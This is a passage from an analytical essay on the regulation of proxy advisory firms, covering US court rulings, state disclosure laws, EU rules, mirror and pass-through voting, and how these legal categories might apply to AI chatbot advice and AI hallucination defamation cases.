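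In 2022, under a new administration, the SEC dropped the second and third conditions but kept the first, along with the new definition. Business groups sued in Texas and Tennessee to restore the dropped conditions, and the two appeals courts disagreed in 2024. The Fifth Circuit partly cancelled the repeal because, in the judges' view, the SEC had not properly explained why it abandoned its 2020 finding that the conditions posed little risk to the timeliness or independence of the advice. The Sixth Circuit upheld the repeal. Both cases concerned the SEC's reasons for the repeal, and neither court decided whether proxy advice was solicitation.

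### What "solicit" meant in 1934

ISS had raised that question in a lawsuit in October 2019. The case was paused twice while the SEC wrote and rewrote its rules, and a district court ruled for ISS in 2024. The SEC appealed and then dropped its appeal without explanation, but the National Association of Manufacturers continued with its own. On 1 July 2025 the appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, also ruled for ISS.

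Henderson began with dictionaries from around 1934, which defined "solicit" with words such as "entreat", "importune" and "endeavor to obtain by asking". A director who wants to win a vote solicits in this sense. A proxy advisor answers a client who has asked for its view, so the client, if anyone, is soliciting. The manufacturers argued that the firms do try to obtain something, which is votes that match their recommendations. Henderson replied that the firms advise others how to vote but don't seek the votes themselves.

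The meaning of "proxy" supported this reading. A person who solicits a proxy asks for the authority to cast the shareholder's vote, or asks that it be used in a particular way. Advice may change how the shareholder votes, but the shareholder still decides. Congress chose the word "solicit", although it could have covered people who affect votes with language as broad as it used elsewhere in the same Act, such as the ban on "any manipulative or deceptive device" in trading securities.

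The manufacturers' most appealing argument was that proxy advisors plainly sway elections, however dictionaries define "solicit." Nobody in the case disputed this influence. Henderson answered that Congress had regulated solicitation, and "influence, even substantial influence, is distinct from solicitation." On this view, a study showing that ISS moves 25% of the vote would not have changed the outcome.

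The reasoning is convincing for a report a client ordered. It is less convincing when a recommendation reaches shareholders who never asked for it, as when the press reported ISS's view of the Warner Bros. deal. But ISS did not want the votes for itself, and Henderson noted that inducing shareholders to vote can still be solicitation if it serves the speaker's separate purpose. If an owner such as Ontario Teachers' had steered Glass Lewis's advice to win a contest, that advice would have come much closer to solicitation.

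The ruling also made the disagreement between the other two appeals courts matter much less in practice, because a firm that isn't soliciting needs no exemption and so has no reason to meet the conditions for one.

### Duties to the client

The D.C. Circuit left the SEC another way to regulate proxy advisory firms, through the Investment Advisers Act of 1940. The Act covers people who, for pay and as a regular business, issue analyses or reports about securities. According to Henderson, it imposes fiduciary duties on most proxy advisory firms. *Proxy Advisory Firms Face New Threat From Old Law at Trump's SEC* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) reported that business groups soon saw the Act as a way to obtain narrower regulation. In December 2025, Executive Order 14366 directed the SEC to expand its oversight of the firms. ISS was a registered adviser in June 2026 and Glass Lewis was not, according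 to the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas in *Institutional Shareholder Services Inc. v. Kobach* (2026).

An adviser owes its fiduciary duty to the client. When ISS misread the bonus targets at Meritage Homes, it owed care to the funds that had bought the report, not to Meritage, which stood to lose the vote. The duty also depends on what the client wants. If a pension fund's policy is to oppose every director who missed more than a quarter of the board's meetings, its proxy advisor should apply that policy accurately, even if the director thinks it is unfair. Treating recommendations as professional advice therefore does little for the companies that pressed for regulation.

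In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the Supreme Court held that the 1940 Act did not apply to the publisher of a newsletter that gave all its subscribers the same impersonal advice. Most of ISS's work is more personal. The Kansas court noted that custom policies governed 90% of the shares on which ISS gave recommendations in 2024.

### Texas and its compulsory warning

Texas tried to regulate proxy advice through its consumer-protection law. Senate Bill 2337, passed in 2025, applies when a proxy advisor considers any non-financial factor. Counsel Stack's *Disclosure of Nonfinancial Proxy Voting Services to Prevent Fraud or Deceit* reproduces the list of these factors, which includes diversity, sustainability scores and any "environmental, social, or governance (ESG) goal, factor, or investment principle".

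The advisor must then warn its client that the advice is not solely in shareholders' financial interest. According to the law firm Foley & Lardner (2025), the advisor must also give the basis for each recommendation and state that the advice "subordinates the financial interests of shareholders to other objectives". It must send the company a copy immediately and put a notice on the front page of its own website.

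Because the list includes governance, the warning could apply to much ordinary proxy advice. For example, an advisor might believe that careless boards lose money and therefore oppose a director who skips board meetings. If attendance counts as a governance factor, the advisor has to announce that it is putting other goals ahead of returns, even though it opposed the director to protect returns.

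An advisor has further duties when it gives clients conflicting recommendations, which ISS does routinely because its clients have different policies. According to the National Law Review, the advisor must notify those clients, the company and the state's attorney general, and disclose which recommendation is provided solely in shareholders' financial interest. Crowell & Moring's *Proxy Advisors Glass Lewis and ISS Continue Fight Against State Attorney General* gives the penalty as $10,000 per violation, or up to $250,000 if the violation affects a consumer aged 65 or older. Clients, the company and any of its shareholders can also sue.

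The state defended the law as protection for investors who buy the advice. In the bill, the Texas Legislature added that a company may have information about the cost of a proposal and could inform shareholders if it were given notice. ISS and Glass Lewis sued, arguing that Texas was burdening speech because it disliked the views expressed. The First Amendment to the US Constitution almost always forbids this, which lawyers call viewpoint discrimination.

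Judge Alan Albright blocked enforcement on 29 August 2025, three days before the law was due to take effect. His order was a preliminary injunction, which holds while the case continues and reflects his view that the firms will probably win. It binds only the attorney general and protects only ISS and Glass Lewis, as Gibson Dunn explained in *Texas Court Blocks Enforcement of New Texas Proxy Advisor Law* (2025). Other organisations that give voting advice remained exposed. One of them, the Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility, separately challenged the whole law, and that case was awaiting a ruling in February 2026, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility v. Paxton*.

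The attorney general appealed the injunction but dropped the appeal in November 2025. In May 2026 the court refused his request to clarify the order, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Glass, Lewis & Co. v. Paxton*. Ballotpedia's *Federal courts block proxy advisor disclosure laws in Kansas and Indiana* (2026) described the Texas case as still pending that summer.

### Kansas and Indiana

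At least a dozen states had bills aimed at proxy advisors by February 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Proxy Firms Expand First Amendment Legal Fight Into More States*. Kansas and Indiana passed laws under which a firm that recommended voting against a company's management had to either produce a written financial analysis of the recommendation's short-term and long-term costs and benefits, or tell clients, the company and visitors to its website that it had not done one. The laws required neither for a recommendation to vote with management, even if the firm had done no analysis.

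Judge Holly Teeter blocked the Kansas law on 24 June 2026 because it burdened recommendations against management but not recommendations in favor. The state argued that the law was neutral because it applied regardless of why a firm opposed management. Teeter replied that the law was not neutral because it singled out opposition. She relied on *Chiles v. Salazar*, a 2026 case in which the Supreme Court found viewpoint discrimination in a law that let therapists support a patient's exploration of gender identity or sexuality but not discourage it. The case matters for any adviser because it shows that speech keeps its constitutional protection when a professional delivers it to a paying client.

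Kansas also argued that the firms had no viewpoint of their own, because clients choose the policies and the firms only apply them. Teeter held that the recommendations were the firms' speech no matter who chose the criteria.

As a fallback, the state argued that the law regulated commercial speech, such as advertising, for which governments can require factual and uncontroversial disclosures. Teeter disagreed because an advertisement proposes a sale, whereas ISS's clients have already paid for its advice when they receive it. She contrasted ISS's advice with an earlier case, *United States v. Wenger*, in which a man accepted millions of a company's shares for recommending its stock on the radio and in a newsletter. The law could make him disclose the payment because he was in effect advertising.

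She also doubted that Kansas could save the law by extending it to every recommendation. The broader law would treat both sides equally but would still force the firms to make statements, and courts usually judge compelled speech by the same strict standard. This reasoning is a greater obstacle to future regulation than her finding on viewpoint, which a legislature could avoid through better drafting.

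Judge Matthew Brookman blocked the Indiana law a few days later. According to the Climate Litigation Database's *Institutional Shareholder Services Inc. v. Rokita*, he was willing to assume that the recommendations were commercial speech and applied a more lenient test, but the law still failed. The state had no evidence that the advice had confused or deceived clients, who choose their own policies and can disregard the recommendations. ESG Dive quotes him as saying that the law "mandates disclosures that could themselves be confusing or deceptive". Indiana appealed in July.

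These rulings are preliminary, and Kansas did not argue that its law could meet the strict standard. Still, judges in three states have now sided with the firms, and the Indiana decision suggests such laws may fail even under a more lenient test.

Free speech does not protect a firm that misdescribes its own service. If ISS promised a client advice based purely on returns but secretly applied emissions targets, it could not escape a fraud claim by calling the result an opinion. Several states have made this kind of claim. Florida sued both firms in November 2025, and Texas, Iowa, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued ISS in May 2026, alleging that it failed to disclose how ESG considerations affected its advice, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *State of Texas v. Institutional Shareholder Services, Inc*. Missouri followed in November 2026 (Dickerson, 2026, *Hanaway sues ISS,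 claims it's secretly pushing ESG agenda*). The states will have to show that ISS misled sophisticated investors about guidelines it publishes on its website, which seems difficult.

### Codes of conduct in the European Union

The EU regulates proxy advisers' methods but not their individual recommendations. Its markets regulator, ESMA, reviewed the industry in 2013, found no clear evidence of a market failure and encouraged the firms to write a code of conduct, which they published in 2014. The revised Shareholder Rights Directive of 2017 gave the code some legal force.

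Under Article 3j of the directive, a proxy advisor must name the code of conduct it follows and report on how it applies that code. A firm that follows no code, or departs from part of one, must explain why. Each year, proxy advisors must also publish the main features of their methods and voting policies, their main sources of information, how they check the quality of their research, whether they talk to the companies they cover, and how they manage conflicts of interest. They must promptly tell clients about any conflict that could affect their advice.

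The directive's requirements don't depend on whether the firm agrees with management or cares about the climate, so the objection that defeated the Kansas law would not apply. They also don't force the firm to disparage its own work. But the directive gives a company no right to see a draft or send clients a reply, and a firm can comply fully while giving poor advice. The directive helps investors choose an advisor by making conflicts of interest and methods easier to examine, but it does little for a company that disputes a recommendation shortly before a vote.

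The directive covers firms that analyse companies professionally to inform investors' votes. The provider of an AI service built for that purpose would seem to qualify. The developer of a general chatbot that occasionally answers a question about a merger probably would not, although the chatbot might reach more shareholders.

### Chatbot answers under the same categories

A chatbot that answers a shareholder's question does not solicit a vote in Henderson's sense, because the shareholder began the exchange. Even the SEC's broader 2020 definition would probably not have covered it, since developers don't market general chatbots as experts in proxy voting. That changes if a company or a dissident investor sets up a chatbot to win votes, because its messages would then serve the sponsor's purpose. It would make little difference that software had written them.

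Professional advice is a closer fit in some respects. A chatbot that reviews one person's savings and recommends how to vote their shares gives more personal advice than Lowe's newsletter did. It is much less clear whether the chatbot's developer is in the business of investment advice, and a voter who asks about a candidate has no equivalent statute to rely on. Without one, the main legal questions are whether the answer counts as speech and whether anyone is liable if it is false.

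In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, considered the first of these questions in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. A mother had sued the company behind Character.AI, an app with chatbots that play characters, after her 14-year-old son's suicide. The company asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing in part that users have a First Amendment right to receive the chatbots' words. Conway allowed the company to raise its users' rights, but she was not prepared to hold at that stage that the output was speech. The company had compared chatbots with video games and films without showing why words assembled by a language model express anything. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case will not produce a final answer.

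Conway drew on a point Justice Amy Coney Barrett made in a 2024 case about social media. If an algorithm carries out people's decisions about what a platform should promote, the result may be their expression, but the link to any human view becomes weaker if they leave the judgement to an AI.

ISS is on the safe side of this line because its staff write the guidelines and its analysts apply them. The position of AI developers is more mixed. When a chatbot declines to recommend a candidate because its developer's published rules forbid it, the answer reflects a human choice. But if it tells a shareholder that a particular merger is underpriced, probably nobody at the developer has ever held that opinion. There is still a good argument for protecting the second answer, based on the shareholder's rights as a listener rather than on the answer being the developer's own view. The shareholder has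 an interest in hearing the answer, and a government could otherwise forbid chatbots to criticise management.

In 2026, Anthropic defended Claude's lists of candidates by saying that they merely applied the criteria in reporters' prompts. Kansas had similarly argued that ISS merely applied its clients' policies, but Teeter still attributed the recommendations to ISS. If courts treated chatbots similarly, developers would gain constitutional protection for such answers, but would find it harder to disown them.

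Sponsored answers are the easiest case. A chatbot that recommends an expensive flight because the airline has paid for it resembles Wenger and his shares more than ISS. A rule requiring it to disclose the payment would probably survive a legal challenge in the United States, though the e-book experiment suggests a label would change few decisions.

### False statements about people

Protected speech can still be defamatory. The opinion that a director deserves to lose is safe from a defamation claim, but a false factual claim that she missed two of five board meetings could damage her reputation. ISS made this kind of mistake at Spok, where it guessed wrongly which director had been absent.

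A Georgia court applied defamation law to a chatbot in May 2025, in *Walters v. OpenAI*. Frederick Riehl, the editor of a website about guns, had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit. It told him that the suit accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzlement, which was entirely invented. Riehl soon established that the claim was false and did not publish it. Walters sued OpenAI and lost on three grounds:

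- In the circumstances, a reasonable reader would not have taken the statement as fact. ChatGPT had warned Riehl about its limits, and he did not believe it.
- Walters could not show that OpenAI was at fault. He was a public figure, so he needed evidence that it knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the risk.
- He admitted that he had suffered no loss.

The ruling is narrower than a general immunity for chatbots. A private person who lost a job because an employer believed a similar answer would have a stronger case on every point. The first ground also depends on how much people trust AI. A developer that advertises its model as more accurate than a doctor or an analyst will find it harder to argue that no reasonable person would believe it, even with a disclaimer. A related disclaimer in Glass Lewis's reports describes each recommendation as a statement of opinion. That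 is a fair description of a recommendation to vote "against", but a wrong attendance record in the same report would still be a factual error.

Other disputes have ended without a ruling. The activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta over its chatbot's false claim that he had taken part in the attack on the US Capitol, and the two sides settled in August 2025.

### The SCHUFA judgment

European data-protection law can treat some advice as a decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Even then, the person must normally have safeguards such as human review and a chance to contest the result.

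SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA gave her the score and a general outline of the method, but kept the details secret. It argued that Article 22 did not apply to it because it only supplied information and the lender made the decision.

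The EU Court of Justice rejected this argument on 7 December 2023. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led to refusal of a consumer loan.

The judges were concerned about a gap in protection if only the lender's refusal counted as the decision. The applicant could then demand an explanation only from the lender, who didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA knew but would not have had to tell her. In a second case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the court held that people are entitled to an understandable account of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A company that pleads trade secrecy must give the disputed information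 to a regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation.

The first section defined an AI verdict by formal authority, so a score counted as advice if it went to a loan officer with the power to overrule it. Under the SCHUFA judgment, the score's status depends on what the officer does with it. The same score can be advice at a bank that investigates every borderline case and a decision at a bank that doesn't, so the agency's duties depend partly on how its customers use the score.

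The judgment applies most naturally to AI that ranks job applicants or flags tenants for landlords, where one organisation buys a verdict about an identifiable person and acts on it. Its reasoning might also cover a hospital whose doctors nearly always accept an AI's diagnosis, though a diagnosis is not a contract. The judgment fits shareholder voting badly because the GDPR protects people and not companies, ISS's analysts take part in its recommendations, and the outcome depends on thousands of investors. A director would have the best claim if an AI system opposed them and robo-voting funds then removed them, but few directors lose their seats this way.

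### Regulating by actual influence

Henderson and the EU judges faced similar arguments but reached opposite results, largely because they were reading different statutes. Supporters of the European approach can argue that an advisor's errors do more damage when more voters share them. In the example with eleven voters, an advisor with one follower improves the vote, while an advisor with six decides it alone. The advisor's words are identical in both cases, so a law based only on the wording will treat them the same. Advisors also have a strong incentive to call their product an opinion if the label frees them from duties, and the person judged can't easily hold anyone else responsible.

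Influence is hard to measure. A lender that refuses nearly every applicant with a low score may be following the scores, or it may have reached the same conclusion from the same unpaid debts. The cutoff method could distinguish the two, but few regulators will have the data for it. Influence also varies between audiences, as it did between companies in Malenko and Shen's study, so under a single threshold the same recommendation could count as a decision at one company and an opinion at another.

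The deeper objection is that regulating influence burdens anyone who is widely believed. A newspaper whose endorsements swing local elections would owe more duties than a rival that nobody trusts, and a film critic could become subject to regulation because their reviews were reliable. A medical AI that becomes more accurate should persuade more doctors, so its developer would face heavier obligations for improving it. In the United States, the First Amendment would probably rule out such a law for most kinds of advice. Speakers also can't control, or always know, how closely other people follow their advice.

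The SCHUFA ruling avoids much of this because it covers only automated judgements about particular people, with serious consequences for them. A newspaper endorsement falls outside it, since journalists write the endorsement and voters make up their own minds. The EU's AI Act will use a related test. Some AI systems in sensitive fields such as hiring and credit will be exempt from its strictest duties if they don't materially influence decisions. For elections, however, the criterion is intended use. The Act lists systems meant to influence how people vote, which would cover a campaign's persuasive chatbot but not, on a plain reading, a general assistant that happens to sway its users.

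A narrower rule could attach duties to the arrangements that put advice into effect, such as ballots that software fills in, loan refusals that nobody reviews, or findings that appear in a medical report unless the doctor deletes them. Regulators can observe these arrangements without estimating anyone's persuasiveness, and the people who set them up can change them. The rule would not affect critics and newspapers. But it also would not cover a chatbot that persuades a million voters in separate conversations, because each voter still has to cast the vote.

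## Duties on those who rely on advice, and limits on market power

Regulators can also hold investors responsible for using recommendations carefully, or try to make investors less dependent on two firms, without regulating the recommendations themselves. The SEC has worked mainly on investors' duties since 2019, while the White House and the antitrust agencies turned to the firms' market power in late 2025.

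### The 2019 guidance

The SEC's 2003 rule required investment advisers to have voting procedures but did not specify how closely they should check a proxy advisor's work. The agency addressed this in its *Commission Guidance Regarding Proxy Voting Responsibilities of Investment Advisers* (2019), which the commissioners approved three to two. Ropes & Gray's *SEC Issues Guidance to Clarify Investment Advisers Proxy Voting Responsibilities* (2019) describes the guidance as a step towards more oversight without more regulation of the proxy advisors themselves.

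An investment adviser has to investigate enough to be reasonably confident that it isn't voting on materially wrong or incomplete information. Before hiring a proxy advisor, it should consider whether the firm has competent staff, explains its methods, and listens to companies about matters such as which peers they are compared with in pay votes. It should also review how the firm handles conflicts of interest. The SEC suggested looking for "context-specific, non-boilerplate" disclosure, such as how much a company had paid the firm for consulting. ISS's general notice that any company might be a client would not qualify, although ISS gives details to investors who ask.

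The adviser could then sample the votes the software has filled in before submitting them, and have a way to consider a company's late reply. It should consider examining mergers and contested elections more closely. If it learns of a credible error, it should consider whether the error affected its votes.

Most of this is what an adviser "should consider" or "could" do, so an adviser has a lot of freedom to decide how much checking is enough. Random sampling is also a poor way to find rare mistakes. In Placenti's count, companies alleged factual errors in 0.12% of reports. If that were the true rate, an adviser who carefully checked 100 random reports would have only an 11% chance of finding an error. Sampling is more useful for finding repeated mistakes, such as software that applies the wrong client's policy. Checking contested votes probably catches more of the errors that matter.

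Checking also costs money, and investors buy advice partly to avoid that cost. If 2,000 clients each examine ISS's procedures, they do much of the same work 2,000 times. But a duty to check could improve votes if it led some investors to do their own research. In the example with eleven voters, the majority is right 80% of the time with six followers and 90% with three. The duty would not produce that gain if managers only added a signed form to their files.

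The SEC said in 2020 that clients may need to know about automated voting before they can give informed consent to it, according to Mayer Brown (2020). *Mirror Voting* (Hu, Bishop and Partnoy, 2026) identifies only one SEC enforcement case against a robo-voter, Toews Corporation, which wasn't following ISS. Toews paid $150,000 in 2022 after voting for every management proposal and against every shareholder proposal at more than 200 meetings, without reviewing the proposals.

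### Permission not to vote

In early December 2026, the SEC issued guidance, Release IA-7041, aimed mainly at passive funds. These include index funds, which hold the shares in a stock index instead of picking companies, and funds that trade by formula. The *Supplement to Commission Guidance Regarding Proxy Voting Responsibilities of Investment Advisers* confirms that an adviser and its client can agree that the adviser will not vote at all, always abstain, or vote only on certain matters. The adviser must fully disclose the arrangement, and the client must give informed consent.

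The 2019 guidance already allowed most of this. The SEC has mainly changed the emphasis by asking advisers to consider whether voting is consistent with a passive client's objectives at all. Almazora (2026) reports in *SEC says proxy voting is optional for advisers with passive clients* that the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, called voting every share "almost an unwritten rule". Two days later he urged advisers to rely less on any single source of voting advice, according to EconoTimes' *SEC Chair Atkins Says Advisers Retain Responsibility for Proxy Votes* (2026).

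An investment adviser that doesn't vote needs no recommendation, so letting advisers agree with clients to vote less addresses one cause of the demand for proxy advice. It helps less with the investors who seem to depend on ISS most, small fund managers who pick their own stocks. They can make these agreements too, but the new guidance concentrates on passive strategies, where the largest managers already have their own analysts. The client that consents is normally the fund, through its board, so savers may have no direct say.

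If too many shareholders stay away, a meeting cannot go ahead. A company needs a quorum, usually a majority of its shares, before shareholders can vote on anything. The SEC cites a September 2026 version of Hu and colleagues' paper, which found that about 3% of meetings would lack a quorum if index funds did not take part. That would be roughly 120 meetings a year, based on the 84,908 meetings over 21 years that the June version covered. The estimate in the June version was about 10%, or 3.8% if every company used the lowest quorum that Delaware law allows. These figures assume that all index funds withdraw together, which the guidance does not require.

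Abstaining solves the quorum problem because abstaining shares count as present, but under some voting rules they also count against the proposal. Suppose index funds hold 30 of a company's 100 shares. Other shareholders cast 27 votes for a proposal and 18 against, and the remaining 25 shares take no part. The company needs 51 shares for a quorum.

| What the index funds do | Shares present | Support among votes cast | Support among shares present |
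|---|---|---|---|
| Stay away | 45 | No valid vote | No valid vote |
| Abstain | 75 | 60% | 36% |
| Mirror the others | 75 | 60% | 60% |

If the index funds abstain, the proposal passes when the company counts only votes for and against, but fails when the company requires a majority of the shares present. About 15% of the items in the June study used the stricter standard.

### Mirror voting

A fund that uses mirror voting casts its shares in the same proportions as the other shareholders. In the example, 60% of the others' votes are in favour, so the index funds cast 18 of their 30 votes for the proposal and 12 against. The funds help make up the quorum without expressing a view of their own.

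Hu and colleagues recalculated about 645,000 votes held between 2005 and 2025 under several rules for index funds. The table gives the results from June.

| Rule for index funds | Outcomes changed | Share of votes studied |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror other shareholders | 12 | 0.002% |
| Follow management | 1,439 | 0.22% |
| Abstain | 1,996 | 0.31% |
| Follow Glass Lewis | 2,346 | 0.46% |
| Follow ISS | 2,890 | 0.51% |

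The figure of 12 is much less informative than it looks, because the researchers assumed that the index funds had split in the same proportions as the whole meeting instead of using the funds' actual votes. If 55% of all votes were in favour and the index funds also split 55 to 45, everyone else must have done so too, and having the index funds copy them changes nothing. The 12 changes arose only from the treatment of abstentions. When the researchers required index funds to vote on every item, no outcomes changed.

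This method can miss a changed result, as an example in the same paper shows. A director wins with 5.5 million of 10 million votes. Index funds cast 2.7 million votes for the director and 0.3 million against, while everyone else casts 2.8 million for and 4.2 million against. Under mirror voting, support falls to 40% and the director loses. A researcher who knew only the 55% total and made the June assumption would find no change.

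The revised abstract is more cautious. Hu and colleagues now estimate that mirror voting would have changed under half a percent of results, and perhaps far fewer under some counting methods. Half a percent of a sample as large as the June one would be about 3,200 votes. They still find mirror voting the least disruptive of the mirroring rules they studied, but they don't endorse any particular reform.

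Atkinson and Macey (2026), in *Mirroring the Market*, support mirror voting in principle but argue that copying only the votes cast is not neutral. They imagine a company with 50 shares held by an index fund and 50 by active investors. The active investors vote only one of their shares, in favour of a proposal. Because all the votes cast are in favour, the index fund votes its 50 shares the same way, which creates a quorum and passes the proposal. Turnout is very rarely that low, but the example shows how mirroring can pass a proposal that few active investors voted for. Atkinson and Macey would have funds copy abstentions and absences as well, depending on the voting rule. A fund would then sometimes have to withhold its shares, and the meeting might fail for lack of a quorum.

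Mirror voting could also increase ISS's influence. Suppose index funds cast 30 of every 100 votes, and 21 of the other 70 follow ISS automatically. If the index funds make their own decisions, ISS controls 21 votes. If they mirror the other investors, nine of their 30 votes also follow ISS, which brings its total to 30. Mirroring reduces ISS's influence only if the index funds had relied on it more than other investors did. The largest managers appear to have relied on it less, at least on shareholder proposals, where they have often voted against its advice.

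Hu and colleagues reply that other shareholders can't simply be voting as ISS recommends, because mirror voting changed 12 outcomes while following ISS changed 2,890. They are right, but many shareholders could still follow ISS, and the figure of 12 depends on the doubtful assumption. A better test would use the funds' disclosed votes to compare how often index funds and other investors depart from ISS's recommendations.

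Shareholders might also behave differently if they knew that index funds would copy their votes. An activist with 6% of the votes at a company where index funds have 40% would in effect control 10%, because it casts a tenth of the votes that the funds copy. Lund and Talley (2026) examine such strategic behaviour in *House of Mirrors*. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that recounting past votes can't capture it.

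Two bills in Congress would go further than the SEC's guidance. According to Hu and colleagues, the INDEX Act would have the largest fund managers follow their investors' instructions and, where they have none, mirror other shareholders' votes. *119 HR 8265* lists abstaining and mirroring among an adviser's options on non-routine votes, and protects an adviser who uses any of the options from liability. Managers once followed ISS partly because doing so looked legally safe. A law like this could give them the same reason to mirror other shareholders, whether or not that suited their clients.

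### Pass-through voting

Pass-through voting lets a fund's investors choose how their part of its shares is voted. Most programmes offer investors a menu of voting policies rather than asking them about each proposal, and the fund divides its votes according to their choices. If investors with 20% of a fund choose to follow management, the fund votes 20% of its shares as management recommends. The manager still needs a rule for investors who don't choose a policy.

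Participation is growing from a low base. According to Almazora, Vanguard's programme grew from 82,000 participants with $9 billion to 507,000 with $151.3 billion in the year to 31 July 2026. The average holding therefore rose from about $110,000 to $300,000, so the new participants were probably wealthier or included some institutions. Alliance Advisors' *European Proxy Season 2025 Review* says the 2025 programme was open to about 10 million investors in 12 funds. By 2026 it covered 32 funds, so the 507,000 participants were probably no more than about 5% of those eligible.

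BlackRock reported that clients with about $784 billion were choosing their own voting policies in June 2025. Its institutional clients have used this option much more than individuals have. Hu and colleagues put participation at about a quarter of eligible institutional assets, but below 5% of invited individual accounts.

In Vanguard's programme, 38% of assets went to a policy that follows the company's board, 28% to the fund's own policy and 1% to mirror voting. In an Ipsos survey for Vanguard, 85% of investors said it was important for managers to consider their preferences, but the low participation in the programme suggests that most don't want to choose a policy themselves.

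Pass-through voting does not necessarily reduce dependence on proxy advisors, because the menus can include policies from ISS and Glass Lewis. A saver who picks one of these chooses whose advice to follow without assessing the advice itself. The programmes spread votes among several policies, which could make shared mistakes less damaging, but dividing up a large manager's votes also has drawbacks. At a conference summarised by ECGI (2026), Lund warned that large shareholders have more reason to pay attention than small ones, and that activists find it easier to deal with a few large holders than with many small ones.

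### The executive order and antitrust action

President Trump signed Executive Order 14366 on 11 December 2025. The order instructs government agencies and does not itself change what ISS or Glass Lewis may do. *White House Executive Order Aims To Restrict the Influence of Proxy Advisory Firms*, by Gerber, Gonzalez-Sussman and colleagues, sets out its main demands. The SEC is to review its rules on proxy advisors and shareholder proposals, enforce the laws against fraud, consider requiring the firms to register as investment advisers, and assess whether advisers breach their duties by following advice based on non-financial factors. The Labor Department is to strengthen the duties of pension managers.

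The order also asks the SEC to consider whether investors who follow the same proxy advisor could form a "group". US securities law treats investors who act together as one shareholder. A group with more than 5% of a company must normally disclose its holdings, and above 10% its members may have to hand over profits from short-term trades. If twelve funds with 1% each voted as ISS recommended in a fight for control of a company, the SEC might treat them as one shareholder with 12%.

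Brian Daly of the SEC raised the same possibility in January 2026 as an "issue for consideration". Asaro, Altman and Daniel, in *SEC Investment Management Director Questions 'Vote-All' Proxy Practices*, call it a sharp departure from the SEC's earlier guidance. They doubt that investors can act in concert without knowing how the others are voting or even that the others exist, and they expect the industry to challenge any such rule. Their objection seems right, because investors who rely on one source can make the same mistakes without having agreed on anything. The rule would also discourage investors from following good advice, since they would face the same legal risk whether the advice was right or wrong.

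The antitrust agencies are looking at the firms themselves. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was investigating both firms. The order directs the FTC to determine whether they compete unfairly or mislead customers. In August 2026 the Justice Department withdrew a 1987 letter saying it would not take action against ISS. Law360's *DOJ Pulls ISS Letter, Signals Possible Antitrust Enforcement* reports that the department now had "significant competition concerns" about market concentration.

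The letter's withdrawal was not an accusation that ISS had broken the law. A large market share is legal in the United States if a company earns it fairly, so the government would have to show that the firms had excluded rivals or restrained competition. One obvious practice to examine would be combining research with voting software that clients find expensive to replace. Even a successful case would improve votes only if investors then spread themselves among advisors that make different mistakes.

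| Measure | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| SEC guidance of 2019 | In force |
| SEC supplement of 2026 | Issued, and effective once the Federal Register publishes it |
| Executive Order 14366 | In force as instructions to agencies |
| Treating an advisor's followers as a group | Raised by the order and by Daly, and contested |
| 1987 letter on ISS | Withdrawn |
| INDEX Act and H.R. 8265 | Bills |
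| End of the federal rule on shareholder proposals | Proposed by the SEC in September 2026 |

The proposal in the last row could also reduce the demand for advice. The current rule makes companies put qualifying shareholder proposals on the ballot. The SEC's *Rescission of Rule 14a-8's Federal Regulation of Shareholder Proposals* (2026) proposes leaving the matter to state law and companies' own rules.

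### Accountability or political pressure

Supporters see these measures as a check on unaccountable power. Atkins and Daly stress that proxy advisors influence companies without owning their shares, and the Justice Department objects to how concentrated the market is. Macey (2026), in *Mirror Voting Can Prevent Index Funds From Undermining U.S. Stock Markets*, shares the worry about accountability but thinks the order addresses only a small part of the problem. He sees the greater danger in index funds that vote without a strong interest in any one company.

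Critics, including ISS and Glass Lewis, see the state laws on proxy advice as political pressure on unwelcome advice, and judges in three states have blocked those laws so far. In a related complaint about shareholder proposals, the Canadian investor group SHARE accused Atkins of trying to strip shareholders of their rights. *Your Vote Their Permission* (2026) argues that the right to put proposals on the ballot was only ever a concession from the regulator.

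Each view fits some of the measures better than others. The antitrust concern would be the same if ISS supported management on every vote, but the order's concern with diversity and environmental advice would not be. The order's title also describes the firms as "politically-motivated". A duty to check recommendations should also apply to an investor who always sides with management, as it did in the Toews case. The critics' explanation becomes more convincing when officials ask only about advice they dislike.

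The firms changed their policies before any new federal rule. ISS had generally supported certain proposals on climate, diversity, human rights and political contributions, but began judging them case by case. Gerber and colleagues say that Glass Lewis announced the end of its benchmark policy in anticipation of the order. Both firms may also have had commercial reasons, since some large clients were already leaving or asking for custom policies.

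### Human oversight under the EU's AI Act

The closest AI equivalent of the SEC's guidance is the human-oversight duty in the EU's AI Act. It applies to "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring and credit. Under Article 14, the developer must design such a system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

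These duties are not yet in force. They were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment postponed them until 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The National Law Review reported the new dates in July 2026.

The Act places duties on both the developer and the user, whereas the SEC's guidance applies only to the user. That is an advantage, because a bank can't oversee a system whose developer hides how it works. But the Act's list of high-risk uses does not include shareholder voting, and a citizen who asks a general chatbot about a candidate has no oversight duty. Such a duty would be hard to justify, because an investment adviser is paid to act for other people and can spread the cost of checking over many clients, while the citizen decides only for themselves.

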